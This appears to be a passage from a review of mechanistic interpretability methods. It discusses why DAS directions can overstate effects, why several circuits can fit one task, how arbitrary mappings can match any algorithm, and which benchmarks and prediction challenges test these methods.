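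Wu and colleagues also take the 4.2% in the table to mean that the search failed, because a direction that held the information should change far more answers. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components may share a signal, and each would then shift the answer only part of the way.

The comparison with the whole layer doesn't depend on the disputed test, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) develops it into a general check. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole shifts the logit difference by 4 and one direction shifts it by 12, the rest must shift it by about −8. DAS usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to select directions that the rest of the activation counteracts.

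In one sentiment task, a DAS direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the whole activation's effect. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence by itself, but it doesn't prove that a direction is wrong either. The residual-stream direction in the table also has a larger effect than the whole activation, and further experiments by Makelov and colleagues support its role in the model. The binding tags and spatial IDs described earlier are less prone to inflated effects, because researchers calculated them from average activations instead of training them to change the answer.

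### Several circuits for one task

More than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined this problem formally in simple models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for it in pretrained models, mainly GPT-2. They ran an automatic search for a circuit that performs the name task, then repeated it with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections.

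Circuit A had 1,158 connections and circuit B had 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. Across 20 searches, the circuits had 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. When 20 searches differed only in their random starting points, the circuits shared 20 connections out of 6,560, so the penalty was not the main cause of the low overlap.

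Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid circuits and that all of them are active when the model runs normally. The second claim is less certain. Removing one circuit, A, leaves about 93% of the connections in another, B, yet accuracy drops to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. So B cannot simply take over from A. B may need the connections it shares with A, or it may work only when the rest of the model is switched off.

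Choosing between two names is also an easy test for a circuit to pass. With another search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% when they only had to solve the task, but by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Stricter tests may therefore rule out many of the alternative circuits, though evidently not all.

### Several mechanisms in one dataset

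A circuit can also score high on faithfulness while combining mechanisms that the model uses separately. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a mixture of additions and questions about which object is in which box. The search returned one circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes. When they searched for a circuit on each task separately, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on additions. About 70% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in only one of the two separate circuits.

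A circuit found on one version of a task can fail on another version. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for instance by adding a third person to the name task, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in seven, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own problems but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

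Some of these failures may come from the search itself. Chen and colleagues found that attribution patching selected different connections when they changed only the names in the prompts. But their results also suggest that the name task contains more than one mechanism. Three connections alone were enough to solve 86.7% of the problems, and no search that excluded all three produced a good circuit for the whole task. When the researchers separated the prompts by which name came first, the search succeeded without those connections.

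Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores before searching for circuits. This largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

Interchange interventions, such as those used to study belief tracking, depend on a mapping between an algorithm's variables and parts of a model's activations. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that if the mapping can be any nonlinear function, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network.

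Suppose the mapping is a lookup table, every input produces a different activation, and later layers can produce any answer the algorithm might give. Because each activation identifies the whole problem, the table can assign it whatever value the proposed variable should have. When the researcher changes that variable, the table contains an activation that leads to the predicted answer. For "(3 + 4) × 2", the table could include an entry for 3 + 4 even if the network doubles each number before adding. The researcher could therefore get a perfect match from the mapping alone, whatever method the network uses.

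Powerful probes raise the same problem, which is why researchers check their selectivity. Researchers usually restrict mappings to linear ones, as DAS does. This makes sense if models represent the variables linearly, but finding a match does not establish that they do. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite an observation by Sutter and colleagues that even linear mappings sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the mappings may learn part of the task. Running the same search on an untrained network, as some probing studies do, would help show how much the mapping can achieve by itself.

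### Benchmarks and predictions

Standard benchmarks make methods easier to compare. InterpBench (2024) tests whether methods recover algorithms that researchers have planted in partly synthetic transformers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) has one track for finding circuits and another for locating an algorithm's variables. Its tasks include the name task and arithmetic.

High scores on such benchmarks need careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues object that MIB rewards the smallest circuit that preserves performance, which assumes that each task has only one essential circuit. For methods that locate variables, results from Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest that training for larger effects can give a method an advantage. MIB also reports the effect of patching the whole activation as a baseline.

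Another test is whether knowing a mechanism helps predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs. Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) report that internal causal mechanisms predict such behaviour, and Victoria Li and colleagues (2025) investigated whether attention patterns can. In a modest example of the same approach, circuit loading helped predict whether models would solve sums written in words.

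*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that applies this test to olympiad mathematics. For a problem that a model has solved, each entry must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions. The organisers write each solution as a short program, so they can change details such as the sides of a triangle and calculate the new answer. A model counts as brittle on a problem if it fails most of the altered versions, and the organisers leave out unclear cases. They planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing. With at least eight models, this gives about 240 test cases. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

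In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a probe was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 percentage points, so the difference between the two methods is uncertain. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for December 1, 2026. The rules allow any signal, including token probabilities, so a winning entry need not identify a mechanism. It would have to beat simple confidence measures to show that looking inside the model helps.

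### The gap in scale

Most of these tests use small models. GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 for their main results because it was the only model that all the search methods supported. The largest model that Rai and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters. The number of connections to search grows quickly with model size, from tens of thousands in GPT-2 to around a million in Llama 3.1 8B. But some findings on reasoning come from much larger models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Opus 4.5.

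The tasks are even further from current use. The name task needs a single word, and most of the circuits for arithmetic, logic and beliefs also explain the choice of one token, whereas an olympiad problem requires a long written solution. Štefánik and colleagues report that altered olympiad problems can mislead even commercial systems such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro. Outside researchers can measure such failures, but without access to the weights they cannot patch activations to find the cause.
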